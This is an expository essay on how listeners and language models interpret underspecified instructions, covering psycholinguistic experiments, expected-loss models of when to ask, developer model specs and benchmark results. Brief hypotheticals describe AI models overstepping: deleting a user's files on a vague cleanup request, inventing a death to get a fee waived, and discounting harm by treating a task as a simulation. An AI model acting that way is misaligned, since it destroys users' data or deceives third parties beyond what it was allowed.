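This doesn't mean relevance theory treats hearers as self-centred, since the most relevant utterance a speaker can produce depends partly on what she knows. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson argue that hearers reason about the speaker's mind throughout interpretation, though they no longer regard this reasoning as general mind-reading applied to speech. But the stopping rule alone doesn't predict how quickly a hearer will think of what the speaker knows.

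### What listeners look at while they hear an instruction

People tend to look at an object as they start to think a speaker means it, so eye movements can reveal readings they consider only briefly. In 1995, Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues gave people real objects and instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box." One display had an apple on a towel, an empty towel, and a box. On hearing "on the towel", participants often looked at the empty towel, as if the apple should go there. They rarely did so when the display also had a second apple, on a napkin, because "on the towel" then identified which apple to move.

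The instruction was the same in both displays, so the objects in view must have changed which reading was easiest. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners choose a reading from the words alone and consult the situation only afterwards. But speaker and listener could see the same objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether listeners relied on knowledge they shared with the speaker or just on their own.

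In 2000, Boaz Keysar and colleagues tested how people interpret instructions when the simplest reading conflicts with context. A participant and a speaker sat on opposite sides of an upright grid with objects in its compartments. Some compartments were closed on the speaker's side, and the participant could see which ones. In one trial the participant saw three candles, but the smallest was in a closed compartment. When the speaker asked for the small candle, she could only have meant the smaller of the two she could see. Participants still often looked at the candle she couldn't see, and sometimes reached for it.

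Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners begin with everything they know and then use common ground to correct mistakes. Similarly, a hearer might think of deleting all three old backups and only then remember the audit. But the hidden candle was also the best match for "small", so the wording favoured the wrong object. Participants may also have thought the speaker might know something about what was in the closed compartments, since people often know about things they can't currently see.

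In 2003, Joy Hanna, Tanenhaus and John Trueswell removed the difference in fit by using objects that matched the description equally well. Participants followed instructions such as putting a blue triangle on "the red one", with two red triangles on the board. In some trials the speaker knew about only one of them. From early in the phrase, participants favoured the triangle that both people knew about, so common ground influenced the interpretation as it formed rather than only correcting it afterwards. Participants still paid some attention to the triangle that only they knew about, which suggests common ground did not completely exclude it.

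Daphna Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson (2016) proposed that listeners use both perspectives at once and give each a weight. In its simplest form, their idea is

P(*o* | *u*) = *w* · P_shared(*o* | *u*) + (1 − *w*) · P_own(*o* | *u*).

Here *o* is an object and *u* is the speaker's description. P_shared is the probability of *o* if the listener considers only what both people know about, and P_own is its probability if the listener considers everything in their own view. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives common ground more influence.

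Applying the formula with invented weights shows why the candles and the triangles could produce such different behaviour. A listener who considers only the shared candles would choose the smaller one, while a listener who considers all three would choose the hidden one. The two red triangles fit the words equally well, so each has a probability of 1/2 from the listener's own view.

| Weight on common ground | Shared candle | Hidden candle | Shared triangle | Secret triangle |
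|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 85% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 30% |

A listener with a weight of 0.4 would favour the wrong candle and the correct triangle without changing strategy. The formula can therefore fit both experiments, but it doesn't explain what determines the weight, so it needs evidence from other situations.

*Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* reports an experiment in which the same people took turns as speaker and listener. They gave more weight to their own perspective when speaking and to their partner's when listening. In both roles, they relied more on their partner's perspective as the conversation went on. These results fit the idea that the weight people give each perspective can change, and suggest that listeners may compensate for speakers who fail to consider them.

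In the case of the backups order, weighting would let the agreement influence the hearer without guaranteeing that the January file survives. But the agreement is probably easier to neglect than the barriers in these experiments, because the hearer would have to remember a promise made last week, while participants could look at the objects and barriers throughout.

### Adapting to a speaker whose omissions mislead

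A listener who repeatedly misunderstands the same speaker should become less willing to fill in what that speaker leaves out. Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues tested this in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence* with 96 people, who had to work out which of three coloured shapes a partner meant. Each participant played with two partners, one who chose messages with the listener in mind and one who chose at random from the true messages. With each partner, participants saw 24 ambiguous messages and 8 clear ones, and learned the right answer after every choice.

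In the ambiguous trials, a message such as "green" might fit both a green square and a green triangle. The partner could have said "triangle" but had no message for "square", so a considerate partner who said "green" must have meant the square. With both partners, participants mostly chose the shape this reasoning supports, but their confidence grew with the considerate partner and fell with the random one. Neither change occurred for clear messages, so participants hadn't just come to distrust everything the random partner said.

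Listeners had good reason to keep choosing the same shape. Even with the random partner, it was the right answer two thirds of the time, because that partner had only one way to describe it and two ways to describe the other shape. Listeners can therefore learn that a choice is less reliable without changing it, so an experiment that recorded only choices would have missed most of the adaptation.

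Naszádi and colleagues suggested that in ordinary conversation, lower confidence might lead people to ask for clarification. They reported a follow-up in 2026. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the results and uses the same task to test language models. Participants built structures from coloured blocks by following written instructions. If an instruction asked for a stack of blue blocks and the next step mentioned only "two blocks", people usually assumed those should be blue too.

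Each of two speakers gave twenty instructions, of which eight were complete and twelve left out a colour or a number of blocks. Carrying over the missing detail from the previous structure always gave the right result with the reliable speaker, but did so in only four of the twelve cases with the unreliable one. After each attempt, participants saw the structure the speaker had wanted. Both speakers left out details equally often, so participants could tell them apart only by whether the omissions misled them.

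Participants could type questions but never received answers. Half asked none, and the other forty asked more often when the speaker was unreliable.

| Speaker | Questions asked | Share of the forty askers' trials | Average per asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 297 | 37.1% | 7.4 |
| Reliable | 220 | 27.5% | 5.5 |

The percentages cover all twenty instructions from each speaker, including the eight complete ones. If every question had concerned an incomplete instruction, the askers would have queried about 62 per cent of the unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions and 46 per cent of the reliable speaker's. If we include the people who never asked, the rates across all instructions fall to about 19 and 14 per cent.

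The difference suggests that people noticed whose omissions were risky. They weren't learning to ask because asking worked, since nobody answered their questions. But 220 questions to the reliable speaker is still a lot, and it means that many askers stayed cautious even when their first reading was consistently right. The totals don't show whether most of the forty asked slightly more often or a few asked much more often. People who never asked may have been just as uncertain but seen no point in typing questions that nobody answered.

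With the unreliable speaker, some people kept carrying over the missing detail, but with less confidence, while others began to vary their guesses. Varying them may not have helped, because carrying over the detail was right for a third of the incomplete instructions, and a random guess among several colours and heights would probably have been right less often.

Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, also finds that people's confidence rises and falls with the speaker's competence, both in a game with coloured shapes and in a building game. Some people didn't adapt at all. In her computer model, differences between people come from how competent they expected the speakers to be and how far they applied what they learned about one speaker to the next.

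The same model suggests that listeners can misjudge a speaker by starting from their own view. Participants in the game with shapes adapted after messages that were ambiguous to them, even when those messages were unambiguous to the speaker. They apparently learned from their own difficulty in interpreting the message instead of working out what the speaker had been trying to do. The hearer of the backups order could make the same mistake by concluding that the user gives careless instructions, when she reasonably believed they both knew the hold was over.

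Listeners may not always need a theory of the speaker to adapt to her. If only one dog is in view, "the big dog" wrongly suggests that there is a smaller one. In an eye-tracking study, Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) found that enough such descriptions could change what listeners inferred, even without any information about the speaker's competence. People who adapt to an unreliable speaker may therefore be tracking which inferences have failed rather than reasoning about why she speaks as she does.

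### When people decide not to reason further

Suppose a computer program refers to a green square and a green triangle equally often, and picks at random among the true messages for each. If "green" is its only message for the square but one of two for the triangle, "green" is twice as likely to refer to the square. Under the Rational Speech Acts model, a listener should therefore give the square a probability of 2/3, even though the program has no intentions to infer.

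Mayn, Duff and colleagues tested this prediction in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages* by asking people to divide 100 points among the possible shapes. They analysed responses from 79 participants, who knew that the program chose messages at random. In every condition, at least 65 per cent of participants gave the two matching shapes about 50 points each. Only a handful gave ratings close to the predicted 66 or 67.

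Training participants to list every message that could describe each shape didn't help. They later did this with 95 per cent accuracy, so they knew the alternatives, but they still ignored them when dividing their points. Nobody had told them that the program referred to each shape equally often, so 50 points each would be correct if they assumed that it referred to the triangle twice as often because it had twice as many messages for it. Mayn and colleagues think few people would have made such an elaborate assumption.

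At the other extreme, some participants treated the program as if it had chosen its message to help them, despite the instructions. They seem to have found it easier to reason about a speaker's intentions than to calculate how likely each message was. This fits poorly with the Rational Speech Acts model, in which any listener who reasons about a speaker also calculates those probabilities correctly.

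People also seem to reason less deeply when they expect little from the speaker. In Mayn's dissertation, participants were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally if they believed it came from a four-year-old or ChatGPT rather than an adult. When asked directly, they rated ChatGPT's competence very highly, so they may have doubted that it would try to be helpful. Mayn sees this as support for relevance theory's claim that hearers look for an implied meaning only when it seems worth the effort.

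The evidence for that explanation is indirect. Different people judged each speaker, so the experiment can't show that anyone reasoned less deeply about a child than they would have about an adult. They might have considered the child's limited ability and then miscalculated the chances, as people did with the random program. Mayn also found that logical reasoning and the ability to think about other people's mental states predicted success in these games, but working memory did not. If effort limits interpretation, the limit doesn't seem to be simply working memory.

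In *Cognitive Processing of Miscommunication in Interactive Listening*, Roche, Zgonnikov and Morett tracked listeners' eye and mouse movements while a speaker's ambiguous wording caused misunderstandings. A cue in the surroundings that made a misunderstanding more or less noticeable affected how much effort listeners put into processing the language.

The experiments support a moderate version of relevance theory's account. Shared knowledge can influence a listener from the start, so people don't always have to finish a self-centred reading before they correct it. But information the speaker lacks can still compete with shared knowledge, and people often avoid calculations that would improve their guesses.

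People could choose the same reading with both partners but rate their confidence lower with one of them. This is harder to explain with a strict stopping rule, since listeners who stopped at the first satisfactory reading might be expected to feel equally sure whenever they chose the same one. People may have kept track of rival readings or only of how often the speaker had misled them, and the ratings can't distinguish these possibilities. In either case, someone can decide to keep the January backup and still have good reason to check with the user before deleting the other two.

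## Deciding whether to act, ask or state an assumption

Norvig and Wilensky imagine a driver who is about to enter a junction when a traffic officer says "don't – stop". The officer may mean "Don't stop" or "Don't. Stop." A program that uses weighted abduction acts on the reading with the better score, however small the difference. Norvig and Wilensky think it would be wiser to recognise the ambiguity and look for more information.

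Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that the officer meant "Don't stop". If we score a possible collision as a loss of 1,000 and a needless delay as a loss of 5, the average loss is 490 for driving on and about 2.6 for stopping. The driver should therefore stop, even though the officer more probably meant the opposite. The best action depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on what the speaker probably meant.

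Replacing penalties with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Charniak and Goldman's program would give each reading of the officer's words a probability, but Norvig and Wilensky point out that it wouldn't help decide what to do next. They suggest extending such programs from Bayesian networks to influence diagrams.

### Expected loss

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also includes the decision-maker's choices and the value of each outcome. For "Delete the old backups", the uncertain facts include whether the January hold still applies. The hearer can delete two files, delete three, or ask. An arrow from the user's words to the choice means the hearer knows the words when choosing. No arrow runs from the hold to the choice, because the hearer can't observe whether the user has lifted it.

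Norvig and Wilensky add that an influence diagram could direct the search to the important parts of the network. The hearer needs to know whether the audit is still going on, because the answer could change which files to delete. The user may have left out the exception from haste or because it seemed obvious, but the reason doesn't affect which files to delete, so the hearer doesn't need to work it out.

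The expected loss of an action *a* is its average loss over the possible readings *r*, weighted by their probabilities:

expected loss(*a*) = Σ P(*r*) · loss(*a*, *r*).

The hearer chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. For the backups, we use the probabilities from the Rational Speech Acts calculation with two readings, 12/13 for B and 1/13 for C. Suppose wrongly deleting January has a loss of 100, because the auditor will ask for it. Wrongly leaving it has a loss of 5, because it takes up space until the user notices and gives a second order. Asking has a loss of 2 for the delay and interruption, and we assume for now that the user always answers correctly.

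| Action | Loss if the hold stands (B) | Loss if the user has lifted it (C) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete January, February and March | 100 | 0 | 92.3 |
| Delete February and March, and say that January was kept | 0 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Ask about January first | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The hearer should delete two files and tell the user about the third. Here the best action matches the most probable reading, but it doesn't if the user says "Delete *all* the old backups". Reading C then has a probability of 73 per cent, and reading A, on which the user has forgotten the hold, has 27 per cent. Deleting all three files follows the more probable reading but has an expected loss of 27.3. Keeping the January backup has an expected loss of 3.6, assuming a user who had forgotten the hold would be glad of the reminder. Asking has a loss of 2, so the hearer should ask.

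### What a question is worth

A question is useful only if the answer might change what the hearer does. Its value is the expected loss of the best action available now minus the expected loss of acting after the answer. For the original order, a reliable answer would reduce the expected loss from 0.38 to zero, so the question is worth 0.38, but asking it adds a loss of 2.

If *p* is the probability of reading C, keeping January has an expected loss of 5*p*, and deleting all three files has an expected loss of 100(1 − *p*). Asking has a loss of 2, so it is the best option when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.98. Although the hearer is most uncertain when *p* is 0.5, asking is most useful when *p* is about 0.95, where keeping and deleting January both have an expected loss of about 4.8.

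Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave an early statement of this approach in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email and offered help with scheduling appointments. It estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. Doing nothing was best below one probability threshold, acting was best above a higher one, and asking was best in between. Horvitz also recommended designing programs to do less, but do it correctly, when they are uncertain. Deleting two files instead of three follows that advice.

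In *Clarify When Necessary* (2025), Zhang and Choi treat asking as a trade-off between a better result and the burden of interaction. They argue that labelling requests as ambiguous or clear isn't enough to decide when to ask, because one reading may be much more likely than the others, and because users and settings call for different levels of caution. This account of their argument comes from TAIRC's article on evaluating AI systems, *A Reliability Test for Ambiguous Instructions*. The original backups order illustrates their point, since it is ambiguous but doesn't justify the burden of a question in this case.

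The value of asking also depends on why the user left something out. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, a user who says "use any reasonable color scheme" doesn't mind which one is used, so there is no value in asking about colours. A manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" cares about the result, but asking her about each decision hands the work back to her. When people discover their preferences only by seeing a result, asking beforehand may not get a useful answer, and a draft would probably help more.

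A badly worded question can be worse than none. After "Delete all the old backups", the hearer might ask "January as well?" A user who has forgotten that January's backup is on hold for the audit will say yes, so the question raises the expected loss of deleting everything by 2, to 29.3. The hearer could remind her by asking "January is still on hold for the audit. Should I delete it anyway?"

TAIRC considers the request "Review this application and tell me whether it qualifies." Asking which programme and jurisdiction apply is more helpful than asking for "more context", which leaves the user to work out what is missing.

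Stating an assumption often achieves the same thing with less trouble for the user, because she has to reply only when the assumption is wrong. If correcting it took her no more trouble than answering a question, the expected trouble would be at most 2*p*, which is never more than the 2 for asking. But the message has to arrive while she can still put things right. She can still delete the file after reading "I've kept January for the audit", but "I've deleted January because I assumed the audit was over" comes too late.

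### Changing the costs

The thresholds change when a mistake becomes easier to undo or a question becomes more disruptive. The table shows the best action for each probability of C, with the penalty for wrongly leaving January kept at 5.

| Situation | Cost of wrongly deleting January | Cost of asking | Delete two | Ask | Delete three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | 2 | Below 40% | 40–98% | Above 98% |
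| The user is already in the conversation | 100 | 0.2 | Below 4% | 4–99.8% | Above 99.8% |
| A question would stall an overnight job | 100 | 10 | Below 95.2% | Never | Above 95.2% |
| Deleted files are easy to restore | 4 | 2 | Below 40% | 40–50% | Above 50% |
| Deleted files are even easier to restore | 3 | 2 | Below 37.5% | Never | Above 37.5% |

At the original probability of 1/13, or about 8 per cent, the decision changes only in the second row, where the user is already there to answer, so even a small chance that she has lifted the hold justifies asking. When deleted files are easy to restore, the hearer seldom needs to ask and can delete January on much weaker evidence.

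In the third row, nobody can answer until morning, and by this calculation the hearer may delete January once they are more than 95.2 per cent sure that the hold is over. At that threshold, there is still nearly a one in twenty chance of destroying a file the auditor needs. If 100 understates that damage, the threshold is too low. A figure of 1,000 would raise it to 99.5 per cent. Keeping January overnight and leaving a message would probably also do less harm than the 5 assumed, since the user could delete it the next day.

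### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's public Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both companies want their models to interpret requests sensibly instead of literally, and both give special attention to actions that are hard to reverse.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a case much like the backups, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wanted models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions "as appropriate". It also wanted them to take extra care with actions that may be impossible to undo, such as deleting a file.

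OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as understanding what people intend and value, rather than just following instructions literally. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that the model must make such assumptions about preferences visible and let the user correct them.

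OpenAI also warns against a model that interprets too freely and "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as her decision not to send it.

One of OpenAI's new examples closely resembles the January hold. A user asks the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should check whether he wants to make an exception, then order the cake if he confirms. If he mentions the earlier rule and overrides it, the model should order without asking. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the model also shouldn't ask when the sweets are cupcakes for his child's class, since the rule was about his own impulses.

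"Delete the old backups" differs from the order for cake because reading B satisfies both the new order and the earlier agreement. "Delete all the old backups" is much closer to the cake order because it conflicts with the agreement without mentioning it. OpenAI's approach would probably lead to a question here, and the expected-loss calculation gave the same result. OpenAI's approach would not require a question for an order such as "Delete them all, including January, even though it's on hold."

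Mowshowitz would like users to be able to set rules for themselves that take considerable effort to override later. That makes sense for an audit hold, which may exist partly to protect the file from a hurried user. A user who has stopped paying attention could easily approve one quick confirmation.

OpenAI allows models to infer missing details more freely than missing permission. In one case from Clubic, a model writing a marketing plan should take the names of a group's three restaurants from earlier conversations instead of asking which company the user means. In another, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

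Permission can still be implicit. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle in September 2025 that a model may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It compared the model to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. In the 2026 examples that Clubic describes, a model booking a business trip to London proposes limits of $4,000 and twenty-four hours, then stays within them even if exceeding them would benefit the user. A model with permission to pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 must still stop if the bank details change, because the change makes fraud more likely and the user probably didn't consider that possibility when she gave permission.

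These examples matter most when a model works without supervision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says such a model is expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling its effects on the world. In the October revision, OpenAI also wants models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation. Without this rule, a model that was 90 per cent sure the backups were test files might cut the expected harm of deleting January's from 100 to 10 and use that to justify the risk.

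Some of OpenAI's norms address concerns besides the chance of misunderstanding, such as privacy. Suppose a user orders chicken pad thai, and an old email shows that she told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask before adding an allergy note to the new order. If only avoiding harm mattered, adding the note and telling her might be better than waiting for an answer. But OpenAI objects on privacy grounds, because the model would be giving one restaurant information she had shared with another.

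Anthropic reaches similar conclusions in the constitution it published in January 2026. It wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several suggestions, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument rewritten.

Anthropic sees waiting for a reply as a real drawback on long autonomous tasks, and wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as by making clear and reversible choices. It thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. If another AI agent that lacks the authority to approve an action passes on an approval, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved it, not as the approval itself.

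Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two companies give similar practical advice on underspecified instructions, though OpenAI relies more on levels of authority and worked examples. OpenAI's norms are also goals, which the company acknowledges its current models don't yet fully meet.

### How readily to ask

*Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's 2024 draft, made asking questions "when necessary" the default. By February 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the default was to state assumptions and ask "when appropriate". Both versions leave room for judgement because neither phrase specifies how much doubt or possible harm justifies a question.

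One reason to ask readily is that the hearer may leave a reading out of the calculation or misjudge a loss, and the user often knows more about both. In the earlier case of the key stored in the February backup, even the cautious choice of deleting two files would ruin the audit. Telling the user the whole plan before acting might reveal this, although a question about January alone probably wouldn't.

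A hearer may also lack the authority to settle the matter. TAIRC points out that an authorised official may have to decide whether an applicant "qualifies". In that case, a system should leave the decision to the official, because stating its assumptions openly does not give it the right to decide.

The best reply is that frequent questions become less effective. Suppose the user has got used to clicking "yes" and wrongly approves deletion in one out of twenty cases where the hold still stands. The expected loss from asking is then 2 + 5(1 − *p*), and asking is better than keeping January only when the probability of C is above 70 per cent, instead of 40. A hearer who asks about trivial matters makes such mistakes more likely by teaching the user to answer without reading.

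The case for proceeding without asking is strongest on long tasks. If a job has fifty small gaps and each question counts as a loss of 2, asking about every gap adds up to a loss of 100, as much as losing the January backup. If each gap resembled the original backups order, proceeding on the best choice every time would have a total expected loss of only about 19. Repeated questions also remove much of the benefit of leaving details out.

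However, a list of fifty assumptions is hard to check, and even if each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. An early mistake may also affect later steps before the user reads the report. Stating an assumption doesn't protect people who never see it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a careless party invitation could reveal a friend's secret that they have recently stopped drinking.

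Both replies favour asking fewer but better questions. The hearer can proceed where mistakes are easy to undo, point out the few assumptions that matter, and ask before a step that would do lasting harm under a plausible reading. An action isn't worth a question just because it is irreversible. Deleting the February and March files may be as permanent as deleting the January file, but all three readings call for deleting those two, so the hearer has no reason to ask about them given what they know.

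## Testing what language models do with ambiguous instructions

Suppose a user tells a language model to delete the old backups, but the January file is under an audit hold. If the model deletes that file, it may have missed the conflict, or it may have noticed it and concluded that the hold was over. If the model keeps the file, it may have understood the exception or left the file there by accident.

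A good test measures separately whether a model notices the ambiguity, which reading it chooses, and how it handles any remaining doubt. It also includes some unambiguous instructions, because otherwise a model that always asks for clarification would seem good at noticing ambiguity. *Build What I Mean*, the block-building test by Bila and colleagues, comes closest to doing all of this. Other recent tests examine one of these steps in more detail or use more realistic tasks.

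### Noticing that an instruction is ambiguous

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how well ten models recognised ambiguous questions with how they responded to them. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real searches. Human annotators had marked 575 of these as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one part of the study, each model judged whether the questions were ambiguous. In another, it was asked to answer them, and a second model checked whether the response contained a clarification question.

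| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

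GPT-4o recognised 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but it also labelled 62 per cent of the clear ones ambiguous. The difference between these rates is a better measure of how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of question. It was about 24 points for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, 18 for GPT-4o, and less than 2 for Qwen2.5-14B, which was close to chance. The models had some ability to make the distinction, but much less than the first column suggests.

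The models rarely acted on the ambiguity they detected. No model asked for clarification on more than 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and Claude Haiku, which asked most often, asked slightly more often about the clear ones. The prompt told the models to answer directly, which may have made them ask less often. It's unclear which Claude models produced these rates, because Su and Cardie name Claude 3.5 in most of the paper and Claude 4.5 in one table.

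In some runs the models also received Wikipedia passages related to the question. Su and Cardie conclude that the passages did little to help models recognise ambiguity and mostly made questions look answerable. Their figures can be read more favourably, because the gap between the two rates widened for nine of the ten models when they had the passages, so most became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. But no model asked about ambiguous questions more often, and most asked less often. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent. A passage about the 1982 film makes it easy to name an actress, but it isn't evidence that the user meant that film.

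A model can also call a question ambiguous for the wrong reason, which would probably lead it to ask the wrong clarifying question. Human annotators often pointed to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent or a single battle. The models cited scope less, and too often cited a name shared by several people or things.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether models notice missing information in programming tasks. They took 500 software problem reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, all of which its reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. They then used GPT-4o to write a shorter, vaguer version of each. Six models received either the full or the shortened report and could ask questions. An ideal model would ask about every shortened report and none of the full ones. A neutral prompt merely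 allowed questions, while a strong one described them as critical to success.

| Model | Failed to ask about a shortened report (neutral) | Asked about a full report (neutral) | Failed to ask about a shortened report (strong) | Asked about a full report (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
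| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked questions about almost every report, complete or not. The prompt changed how often it asked but did not make it better at telling complete reports from incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that improved on both measures. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under either prompt, although it writes code about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may have been unfair to models that examine the code before deciding what to ask.

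In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step search questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguities. Models often found it easier to notice a false statement in the question, probably because the search results contradicted it. They had more trouble when several people or things fitted a description, or when the user hadn't said what standard to apply. In those cases a model can find one plausible answer and carry on without meeting a contradiction.

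### Choosing a reading and doubting it

Earlier studies gave reason to doubt that models would draw contextual inferences at all. Bila and colleagues cite several, including a 2024 study of atypicality inferences by Charlotte Kurch, Margarita Ryzhova and Vera Demberg. When someone mentions a thing we would have assumed anyway, we may conclude that it is unusual in this case. Kurch and her co-authors found that language models failed to draw such inferences as people do, even though the models had the necessary background knowledge and could identify a redundant remark. The models seem to have failed because they didn't treat the redundancy as a sign that the speaker meant something more.

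The inference in *Build What I Mean* is simpler because the builder only has to carry over a missing colour or number from the previous structure. As in the human version, this always works with the reliable speaker but fails for eight of the unreliable speaker's twelve incomplete instructions.

Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in thirty sessions each. The models replied with the coordinates and colours of the blocks and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After each attempt, they were told which structure the speaker had wanted. With complete instructions, all three were right more than 95 per cent of the time and averaged confidence ratings above 3.85, whoever was speaking. The next table covers the incomplete instructions, with confidence figures from the regression that Bila and colleagues fitted to the ratings.

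| Model | Carried the detail over, reliable speaker | Carried the detail over, unreliable speaker | Confidence, reliable speaker | Confidence, unreliable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 92% | 3.35 | 3.25 |

All three models drew the inference without any examples. GPT's confidence fell sharply with the unreliable speaker and recovered quickly when a reliable one took over. Gemini's confidence stayed low when a reliable speaker followed an unreliable one, a pattern few people showed. Claude's confidence barely changed, and the model kept carrying the detail over even though this was wrong two thirds of the time.

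With the unreliable speaker, GPT's confidence fell only where its reading went beyond the literal words. If GPT had treated the speaker as generally careless, its confidence should have fallen for complete instructions too. We would want a hearer to distinguish in this way between what the speaker said and what the hearer inferred.

But when asked afterwards to compare the speakers, the models tended to describe the unreliable one as leaving out more information, even though both left out details equally often. So a model's behaviour can follow the right pattern while its explanation is wrong.

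The choice of models also affects how far these results apply. In a pilot, Bila and colleagues looked for models that could build accurately and were less confident about incomplete instructions than complete ones. They dropped Llama-3-70B and Grok 4.1, whose confidence was always close to the maximum, and DeepSeek-R1, which made too many mistakes with complete instructions. The remaining three were therefore among the more promising candidates.

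### When a question is worth its price

In a second experiment, Bila and colleagues replaced the confidence ratings with a choice between building and asking. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The model could ask one question per instruction, with a 5-point penalty, and GPT-4o-mini gave a short, correct answer. The penalty was necessary because the models in the pilot had asked about almost every incomplete instruction without it.

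These payoffs make it possible to calculate when a model should ask. Let *p* be the probability that it will build the right structure without asking. Its expected score is then

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

If the answer guarantees success, asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so asking is better when 5 > 20*p* − 10, or *p* < 0.75. For a builder who gets one structure in twenty wrong even with full information, asking earns 4 points on average, so the threshold falls to 0.70.

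With the reliable speaker, *p* is 1 for someone who carries the detail over, so each question wastes 5 points. With the unreliable speaker, *p* is 1/3, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average, while asking earns 5. The next table gives the scores of a perfect builder, who never misplaces a block and always carries the detail over when they don't ask a question.

| Strategy | Points with the reliable speaker | Points with the unreliable speaker | Total |
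|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only the unreliable speaker about incomplete instructions | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| Ask both speakers about incomplete instructions | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Never ask | 200 | 40 | 240 |

Only a builder who knows from the start which speaker is which can score 340, and the models had to find out. Finding out need not lower the score much, though. Suppose the builder starts by assuming that the two types of speaker are equally likely. The chance that the usual inference is right is then 2/3, which is low enough to justify a question, and the answer also shows whether the inference would have been right. If so, the chance that it will be right next time rises above 80 per cent, and the builder can stop asking.

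A simple strategy based on this is to ask each speaker once, then carry details over until doing so causes a mistake, and ask about every incomplete instruction from then on. If the first answer contradicts the usual inference, the builder keeps asking. With the instructions in random order, a perfect builder using this strategy would score about 331 on average, only 9 points less than one who knew the speakers in advance.

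None of the models came close. The scores in the last column follow from the number of questions and the accuracy, which Bila and colleagues report.

| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

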